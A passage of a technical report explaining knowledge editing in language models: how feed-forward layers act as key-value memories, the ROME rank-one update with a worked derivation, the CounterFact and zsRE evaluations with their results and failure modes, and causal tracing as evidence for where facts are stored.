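# Knowledge editing in feed-forward layers: how it changes what language and vision-language models output, and where it fails

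## How feed-forward layers work and what an edit has to achieve

Knowledge editing methods change what a trained neural network outputs about one chosen fact or concept by altering a small share of its weights (the numbers that training produced). Researchers developed these methods mainly for large language models, because facts in such models can be wrong or go out of date, and retraining a whole model for each correction costs too much. Researchers later applied the same idea to vision-language models, which take in images and produce text about them.

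Most of the methods edit the feed-forward layer. Following a single token through the model helps show what such an edit can and can't do.

### One token's path through a layer

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of the early editing work, each vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers, each of which adds another vector to it.

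Take the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and follow the token "Needle". In each layer two components add to its state. Attention brings in information from the states of earlier tokens, and this is how the state at "Needle" comes to reflect the word "Space" before it. The feed-forward layer works on the state at "Needle" alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step for layer $l$ as

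$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. Without bias terms and a rescaling of the input, the feed-forward part is

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,h)$$

The first matrix, $W_{in}$, expands the state to a longer vector, usually four times as long (6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL). The function $\sigma$ then sets negative entries to zero or close to it. Each entry of the result is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix, $W_{out}$, turns the 6,400 activations back into a vector of 1,600 entries, which the model adds to the running state. Many newer models, including Llama, add a gating matrix to the first step, but their second matrix works the same way.

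### Keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but for some years almost nobody studied what they contribute. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the equation above nearly matches that of a neural memory, an older design that compares an input with a list of stored keys and outputs a weighted sum of the corresponding values. In their reading, each neuron is one memory cell. Its row in $W_{in}$ is the key, its activation measures how well the input matches that key, and its vector in $W_{out}$ is the value.

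Researchers tested this interpretation on a 16-layer language model. For ten random neurons per layer, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 6 was most active on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 was most active on text about television shows. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers responded to topics.

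The editing literature also uses the terms "key" and "value", but with a different meaning, which causes some confusion. For Meng and colleagues, the key is the whole vector of activations, $k = \sigma(W_{in}h)$, and the value is the whole vector $W_{out}k$ that the layer returns for it. This report uses the terms in that sense from here on, and they are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. The older per-neuron picture is still in use. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as a sum over individual neurons' vectors.

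### One matrix, two readings

Both pictures describe the same product:

$$W_{out}\,k = \sum_i k_i\, w_i$$

The left side is a single linear memory that returns a value for any key. The right side is a sum over neurons, in which neuron $i$ contributes its output vector $w_i$, scaled by its activation $k_i$. Here $w_i$ is a column of $W_{out}$, but it is a row in papers that write vectors as rows. The two sides are mathematically identical, but reading the layer as a memory or as a sum over neurons suggests different edits.

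A toy layer with three neurons and a two-dimensional state illustrates the difference. Let the output vectors be $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,5)$ and $w_3=(-1,3)$, and let the key be $k=(2,0,1)$. The layer returns $2w_1+w_3=(1,3)$. If an editor wants $(1,5)$ for this key, the residual, which is the wanted value minus the present one, is $(0,2)$.

If we treat the neurons as separate units, we can add the whole change to $w_3$, which becomes $(-1,5)$. If we treat the layer as one memory, we can spread the change over the neurons in proportion to their activations, adding $(0,0.8)$ to $w_1$ and $(0,0.4)$ to $w_3$. Both edits make the layer return $(1,5)$.

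The two edits have different side effects. The first changes the output for every input that activates neuron 3 and no others, while the second changes it for every key that overlaps with $(2,0,1)$, in proportion to the overlap. For the key $(2,0,0)$, the first edit does nothing and the second shifts the output by $(0,1.6)$. For $(0,0,2)$, the first shifts it by $(0,4)$ and the second by $(0,0.8)$, so neither edit is safer in general. ROME's rank-one update is a refined version of the second edit, and the neuron edits that change an image captioner's words are of the first kind.

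### From an output vector to token scores

After the last layer the model multiplies the final state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The product $u_t \cdot h$ is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the fact that all of this is linear up to the softmax. If neuron $i$ adds $k_i w_i$ to the state, it adds

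$$k_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)$$

to the score of token $t$. The factor $u_t \cdot w_i$ never changes between inputs, so anyone can compute it from the weights alone and list the tokens that a neuron favours. The activation $k_i$ sets how strongly it favours them on a given input. One output vector in GPT-2, for example, gives its highest scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

Such lists are only partly reliable. In GPT-2, annotators could connect about 37% of the top tokens of real output vectors with some concept, against 16% for random vectors, which is a clear signal but leaves most tokens unexplained. The 2020 study had used a stricter test, checking whether a neuron's top token was the actual next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. Agreement was near zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the layers above, where chance would give 0.0004%. This is partly because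 the calculation assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix, and ignores what later layers do with the state.

A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's top token. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. Still, the vectors can be used to steer a model's output. The 2022 team cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weight of only ten of them.

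### The editing task

Editing research usually represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is located in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "located in" and the object is Seattle. An edit replaces the object, so that the model completes "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris".

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the task as a condition on the edited model $f_{\theta_e}$. For inputs in the scope of the edit, which are the edited prompt and its equivalents, it should return the new answer $y_e$. For inputs out of scope it should return whatever the original model $f_\theta$ returned:

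$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & x \text{ in scope} \\ f_\theta(x) & x \text{ out of scope} \end{cases}$$

The definition does not cover the consequences of a fact. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, but "France" is neither the new answer nor the old one, so consequences like this need a separate measure.

Locate-then-edit methods, which alter chosen feed-forward weights, are one of several ways to edit a model's knowledge. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, sometimes with a cap on how far any weight may move. Learned editors are trained in advance. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains small networks to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight update. Added memory modules keep the original weights unchanged and add new ones. T-Patcher, for example, adds one neuron per mistake. Retrieval keeps the new facts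 outside the model and puts the relevant one into the prompt. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple version of retrieval beat every weight-editing method they tested.

### Four measures

Four measures now serve as the common yardstick. Here they are for the Space Needle edit.

| Measure | Test after the edit | Correct answer |
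|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The Space Needle is located in the city of … | Paris |
| Generalization | In which city would a visitor find the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Locality | Pike Place Market is located in the city of … | Seattle |
| Portability | In which country is the Space Needle? | France |

Edit success is also called efficacy or reliability, and locality is also called specificity. For vision-language models, generalization includes other images of the same thing. As Yao and colleagues define locality, an edit should leave the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged, even if they are wrong. If the original model placed Pike Place Market in Portland, the model should still answer "Portland" after an unrelated edit.

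Paraphrase tests often change only a few words, so a model can pass them without applying any of the edit's consequences. Yao and colleagues introduced portability to test for those consequences. They replace the subject with an alias, reverse the relation, or ask a question one step removed from the edited fact. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he studied in Ann Arbor. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which changing the US president may also change the correct answer about the president's party. Ren and colleagues note that many studies still leave out portability.

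Papers can also use the same name for different scoring rules. Yao and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer is the model's top prediction. Others, including Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, use a looser rule that only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one. Under that rule, an edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" can succeed when "Paris" has a probability of 2% and "Seattle" has 1%, even though the model would output a third word.

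### One edit, many at once, many in a row

In the usual test, researchers make one edit, measure the result and restore the original weights before the next edit. The scores therefore describe a model with only one changed fact, although almost no one would use the method that way.

In batch editing, the editor computes one joint update for many facts. In sequential editing, it applies updates one after another to the same model, so each edit starts from weights changed by the previous ones and must still work after all the later ones. The choice also affects speed. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), MEND made 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J in 98 seconds by pooling the gradients, while ROME, which handles one fact at a time, took over 12 hours, or about four seconds per edit.

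### zsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the published scores. The older one, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which extracted relations from text by posing each relation as a question. Editing researchers later adapted the questions. Each record now holds a question with its answer ("What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", 1958), a paraphrase of the question, and an unrelated question to test locality, in this case about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. The answers are true, so a model may get some right before any edit, as GPT-2 XL did for about 22% of them.

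Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to remove that advantage. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement for the edited model to produce, which the unedited model tends to rate as less probable than the true one. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and openings for longer text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", to test whether the new location appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it directly. The scoring follows the looser, comparative rule.

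An important addition is the set of neighbouring subjects, which Meng and colleagues found by searching the database Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and the same original object. For Gazi University, these were other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The neighbours' internal vectors lie close to that of the edited subject. As in the toy layer, a change made for one key also affects keys that overlap with it, so damage should appear in these neighbours first. A random question, such as one about an Australian strike, will rarely overlap with anything the edit changed.

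An editing method can look harmless on zsRE's unrelated questions and still do damage on CounterFact's neighbours. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the zsRE questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbours, the share of cases in which the model still preferred the true object fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two datasets were scored differently, so only the sizes of the drops are worth comparing. Yao and colleagues applied one scoring rule to both datasets and found an even wider gap with T-Patcher on GPT-J, where locality was 96% on zsRE and 8% on CounterFact.

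## ROME: changing one fact with a rank-one update

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear memory and rewrites a single association in it. Meng and colleagues developed it more as an experiment than as a tool. They had used causal tracing, which identifies the internal states a prediction depends on, and found that the middle feed-forward layers mattered at the last token of the subject. If those layers store facts, changing what one of them returns for a subject should change the fact the model outputs.

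ROME changes only $W_{out}$ in one layer. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, this was layer 18, where the matrix has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 0.7% of the model's weights. ROME first finds a key that represents the subject, then a value that makes the model output the new object. It then changes the matrix so that it returns that value for that key.

### Finding the key

Suppose an editor wants to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME runs the model on text that ends with "Space Needle" and records the 6,400 activations at "Needle" in the chosen layer. These activations depend partly on the words before the subject. A key taken from one sentence might fit other sentences poorly, so ROME averages over $N$ texts:

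$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a short random prefix that the model itself generates, and $k(\cdot)$ stands for the activations at the last token. The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, but its appendix describes 20, half with five tokens and half with ten. The exact choice hardly matters, since tripling the number of prefixes or adding 50-token prefixes changed ROME's combined score on CounterFact by no more than 0.1. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the score from 89.2 to 86.1.

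The key contains nothing about the relation, because each token in a GPT-style model receives information only from the tokens before it, and "is located in" comes after "Needle". A prompt about the tower's height that starts with the same words produces exactly the same activations at "Needle". The new value will therefore affect every prompt about the Space Needle, including those unrelated to its location.

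### Finding the value

There is no formula for the value $v_*$, because it has to pass through all the later layers before it becomes a prediction. ROME finds it by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and adjusts $z$ step by step to reduce a loss. No weights change at this stage. The loss is

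$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's output distribution with $z$ in place, $P$ is the original distribution, $o^*$ is the new object and $p$ is the prompt. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable after "The Space Needle is located in", with each of the random prefixes in front.

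The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. ROME computes it on a second prompt, $p'$, which always has the form "{subject} is a". If the unedited model continues "Space Needle is a" with "tower", the edited one should do the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

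Without the KL term, the loss would not penalize a new value that made the model treat the Space Needle as a different kind of thing, as long as that thing was in Paris. Meng and colleagues call this problem essence drift, and the KL term reduces it without removing it. When they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one sample from the edited GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard that Microsoft had used for years in Microsoft Office.

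The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss reaches 0.05. If the KL term is zero at that point, the new object has a probability of about 95%. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU. MEND takes about a tenth of a second, but its editing networks must first be trained for hours or days.

### Deriving the update

The last step is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ with $\hat W k_* = v_*$. A huge number of matrices meet this condition, since it sets 1,600 equations for more than ten million entries. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the layer's output for other keys. If the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, the problem is

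$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - W K\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is least squares with an equality constraint, as Gupta and colleagues formulate it. Meng and colleagues reach the same solution by assuming that $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to the facts in the layer.

Let $\Delta = \hat W - W$ be the change in the matrix and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ the residual. The constraint becomes $\Delta k_* = r$. The quantity to minimise becomes $\|\Delta K\|^2$, which equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T)$ with $C = KK^T$. To combine the two, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the constraint:

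$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T) - \Lambda^T(\Delta k_* - r)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero, which gives

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The second step uses the fact that $C$ is symmetric. Putting this $\Delta$ back into the constraint determines $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

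The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, 1,600 + 6,400 = 8,000 numbers fully determine the change, although it generally alters all ten million entries of $W_{out}$ a little. David Bau, one of the two lead authors, had earlier used the same constraint to insert new associations into an image-generating network. That work had to search for the change numerically because the network's layers were convolutional. ROME edits a fully connected layer, so it can use the exact formula.

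### The key covariance

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running GPT-2 XL on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They included every token, not just the names of subjects, so $C$ describes the layer's keys across general text rather than only those tied to stored facts.

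ROME estimates $C$ once per layer and reuses it for every edit to that layer. The formula requires $C$ to be invertible, which takes at least 6,400 linearly independent keys in GPT-2 XL, as Gupta and colleagues point out. In practice the samples are much larger. The overall scale of $C$ doesn't matter, since it cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

To see the effect on the rest of the layer, multiply the update by some other key $k$. Its output changes by

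$$\Delta k = r \cdot \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The update therefore moves every key's output along the residual $r$, by an amount that depends on the key. The fraction is 1 for $k_*$, so its output becomes $v_*$. The output doesn't change for a key whose overlap with $k_*$ is zero after weighting by $C^{-1}$. The weighting shrinks overlaps in directions that are common in keys from ordinary text, which reduces side effects there.

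### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and values and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that it returns every key unchanged. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should make the layer return $v_* = (0,2)$ for the key $k_* = (1,1)$. At present it returns $(1,1)$, so the residual is $(-1,1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $1 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 1 = 1.25$. Dividing the residual by 1.25 gives $\Lambda = (-0.8, 0.8)$, and the update is

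$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this to the identity gives a matrix that maps $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$, as required. An update that ignores $C$ uses $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$, as the memory-style edit of the three-neuron toy layer did. It also satisfies the constraint, but it has a different effect on the outputs for the other two keys.

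| Key | Uses in the sample | Change with $C$ | Change without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), edited | – | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1,0) | 4 | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

With $C$, the output for the often-used key $(1,0)$ changes much less, and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ changes more. The squared changes over all five sample keys sum to 1.6 with $C$ and 2.5 without it. Yet the update with $C$ changes the weights more, with squared entries that sum to 1.36 instead of 1. ROME minimizes the change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text rather than the change to the matrix, so keys that are rare in that text get less protection.

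Real prompts have keys that only resemble the average $k_*$. In the example, the key $(1, 0.8)$ has a fraction of 0.84, so the output moves 84% of the way along the residual. An edit reaches paraphrases and new contexts this way. The same arithmetic applies to other subjects, and no choice of $C$ can stop the edit from affecting a key that is almost identical to $k_*$.

### Results on CounterFact

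Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, restoring the original weights after each edit. One of the other editors, ordinary fine-tuning, changed the second feed-forward matrix of a single layer until the new object was highly probable. Constrained fine-tuning did the same but capped the change to each weight. The team chose the layer for each method, and the cap for the constrained one, by trying several settings on 50 records.

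The table gives percentages under CounterFact's comparative rule, which checks only which of the two objects is more probable. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so a low score in any one of them lowers it sharply.

| Model and editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL**, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
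| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| **GPT-J**, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

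Nearly every method succeeds on the edited prompt itself (first column), so the methods differ mainly on paraphrases and neighbours (next two columns). Fine-tuning carries over to paraphrases but also changes most of the neighbours, and GPT-J still favours the true object on only about one neighbour prompt in ten. Capping the weight changes during fine-tuning protects the neighbours, but more than half of the paraphrases then fail. ROME does well on both, losing 2.7 points of locality on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J.

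Training MEND on CounterFact didn't close the gap, because it raised generalization on GPT-2 XL to 97.0% but lowered locality to 5.5%. The edited model gave the new object to almost every neighbour as well. Knowledge neurons, which edits a handful of selected neurons, raised edit success only from 22.2% in the unedited model to 28.7%.

The comparative rule could hide weak edits, so the paper also reports how far the new object led. On the edited prompts, it led by an average of 97.9 percentage points after ROME was applied to GPT-2 XL, so the model would almost always output it. On paraphrases the average lead was 62.7 points, so in many cases the new object may beat the old one without being the model's answer. For the neighbours, the true object led by an average of only 5.0 points before any edit and 4.2 points after ROME, so the locality scores compare two fairly improbable words.

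On zsRE, where the task is to insert true answers, ROME's edit success was 99.8%, but two learned editors trained on that dataset did better on paraphrases. ROME's advantage was specific to CounterFact, which has harder edits and closely related neighbours.

### What edited models write

Scores for single words don't show whether a model can use a new fact, so Meng and colleagues also had the edited models write longer text. In one case they inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about Curie's collaborators by naming his wife Marie and describing their radiation research. After a ROME edit, it named a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. Given a prompt that called Curie the writer's favourite scientist, the edited model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

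Ordinary fine-tuning also carried the new profession over to differently worded prompts, but the remaining editors did so less consistently. With constrained fine-tuning, Curie developed vaccines in one continuation and discovered radium in another, depending on the prompt's wording. After the MEND edit, he discovered the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel in one passage and worked in medicine in the next.

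The team also checked a different physicist, Robert Millikan, whom the unedited GPT-2 XL wrongly labeled an astronomer. The model's output still labeled him an astronomer after ROME's edit to Curie, as locality requires, but after MEND's edit it placed him in medicine too.

After ROME edits, some of GPT-2 XL's continuations combined the new fact with facts the model already had. The model placed Liberty Island near Loch Lomond after an edit moved the island to Scotland, and it placed the Eiffel Tower across from St. Peter's Basilica after an edit moved the tower to Rome. Neither the lake nor the church was part of the edits. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often an edited model makes such inferences correctly.

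### Human ratings

Fifteen volunteers compared passages about 50 inserted facts. For each fact, they saw one passage from the unedited GPT-2 XL, one from the model after ROME and one from the model after constrained fine-tuning, without knowing which was which. They ranked the passages by consistency with the inserted fact and by fluency, making 150 judgements on each.

Raters were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent than that of constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent. The automatic fluency measure, which drops when text repeats itself, was nearly the same for both methods (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning). An edit can evidently make text worse in ways that a check for repetition won't detect.

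The consistency and fluency rankings did not penalise invented details. One edit changed Marián Hossa's sport from ice hockey to baseball. In ROME's passage, Hossa admits that he lacks a good fastball, and the text then describes him as the first African-American in the big leagues. All three raters put this passage first in both rankings.

*Long-form evaluation of model editing*, a later study by Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), used a stricter test. It had the edited Llama-2-7b-chat write pairs of short articles, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely connected to it. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article would be about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. Graduate students in computer science rated these articles on a seven-point scale, along with articles from the unedited model and articles the researchers wrote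 as if the edit were true.

ROME again did well on consistency with the edit, scoring close to the human writers. Raters preferred the unedited model on almost everything else except staying on topic, including consistency with facts that the edit should have left alone. The 2022 evaluation had not covered those other facts. The rated sample had only 12 edits, but in separate annotations of the same kind of text, ROME's passages also supported fewer of the true statements about the subject and its surroundings. Rosati and colleagues then rated several hundred more passages automatically and saw the same drop in factual consistency for ROME.

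### Limits that Meng and colleagues stated

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues presented it as a way to study how models store knowledge and wrote that they didn't intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. They developed a separate method, MEMIT, to insert many facts at once.

An edit also works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME stores the new value under a key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key, whose value the update hardly changes.

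The third limit is that even after a successful edit, the model invents plausible details that have no basis and are probably false, such as Hossa's fastball. Some of this is hard to avoid when the inserted fact is false, since no true details exist to support it. But the team saw it as a general weakness of language models as sources of facts, and warned against relying on them as an authority in critical settings. They also noted that they had tested only facts that fit the subject–relation–object form, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

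Later researchers have tried to extend the method without changing the basic update. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), for example, tests edits in layers 5 to 20, including a variant that edits several layers for the same fact. The experiments stopped at six layers because general scores on CounterFact had clearly begun to decline.

### Lower success in later tests

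The 2022 scores hold up when other researchers repeat the same test. Gupta and colleagues edited 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time, with a corrected version of ROME. The original code computed keys inconsistently, and some of its edits could break the whole model. On Llama-2-7B, a newer model, edit success was 100%, generalization 96.7% and locality 80.8%.

ROME's locality drops sharply when the edited statement appears in the prompt. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's prompts about neighbours, so that a question about Montesquieu's native language followed a sentence about Danielle Darrieux's. Locality fell from 78% to 52% for the unedited GPT-2 XL, and from 76% to 14% after a ROME edit. Constrained fine-tuning, which had looked worse than ROME on the original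 prompts, scored 38% on the new ones.

The algorithm suggests why the original test missed this. The edited layer outputs ROME's new value in full only when it receives the subject's key, and the usual test prompts about neighbouring subjects never mention the edited one. When the text does mention the edited subject, attention can carry the new value to later words, even unrelated ones. In an example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, an edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, and any mention of the Louvre then led GPT-2-medium to output that Obama was born in Rome.

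Measured edit success also depends on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied the corrected ROME to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, again with one edit at a time. Success was 95.5% under the usual editing test. When the model had to write its whole answer without help from the correct one, success was 58.5% on the original questions and 41.1% on paraphrased ones. The newer Llama-3-8B did somewhat better, at 69.1% on the original questions.

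On CounterFact, edit success for Llama-2-7b-chat fell less, from 99.6% to 83.6%. But on paraphrases, Yang and colleagues found only 45.2% success even under the usual editing test, which measures how many words or word pieces of the new answer the model predicts correctly. Gupta and colleagues reported 96.7% on the same dataset with a closely related model. The two teams' settings may have differed in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from the comparative rule, which only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one.

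## Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

ROME edits a single layer, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing, an experiment that changes a model's internal states during a run but not its weights. Tracing can show that a layer takes part in recalling a fact, but it doesn't establish that the layer's weights store the fact or that the layer is the best place to edit it. Locate-then-edit methods depend on choosing the right place to edit, and that choice needs separate evidence.

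### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its state at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which destroys most of the information about the subject, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace the state at one token and one layer with the saved clean state. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that state carried much of the information needed for the prediction.

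Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability after restoring the state $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it comes back with $h$.

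### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a state had a large effect in two places: the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is expected because the model's prediction comes from there. Restoring just the layer-15 state at the last subject token brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

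A state contains everything earlier layers added to it, so the team also restored the contributions of feed-forward layers and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Both figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's contribution had almost no effect. This kind of tracing can narrow recall down to a range of layers, but it gives weak grounds for choosing layer 18 over layer 16.

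Another test supported the role of the feed-forward layers. The researchers again restored a clean state, but froze the feed-forward outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. A clean early state apparently helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

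Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. The important token was "Windows" for a question about who made Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, although neither is the last token of its subject. The best layer also varied. When the team picked it separately for each fact, restoring one state at the subject's last token brought back about 11 points on average, compared with 8.7 for the best fixed layer. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, since picking the highest of 48 values favours those that are high by luck.

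### The localization hypothesis and its first test

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that each middle feed-forward layer receives an input that identifies the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the state. Under this hypothesis, the additions build up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

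This hypothesis is about weights, but tracing had changed only activations, so the team tested it by applying ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token. Generalization and locality both peaked there in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens did poorly on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects or both. On average, the best places to edit were those where tracing effects were large.

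The team also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the layers where tracing had shown an effect for attention. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new location when given the prompt used for the edit. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it called the tower a symbol of France. This fits the idea that late attention only passes on information that earlier layers have retrieved. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning instead of a rank-one update.

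The layer searches reported in the paper's appendix fit the hypothesis less well. For ordinary fine-tuning of the same feed-forward matrices, the team found that the best layer was the second in GPT-2 XL and a late one in GPT-J. For constrained fine-tuning, it was the first layer in both models. If the best layer to edit were simply the one that stores the fact, it shouldn't depend on the editing method.

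### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to edit it at nine of the model's 28 layers. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with larger tracing effects at a given layer should be easier to change there.

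They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that came back after restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers. Their measure of edit success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieved:

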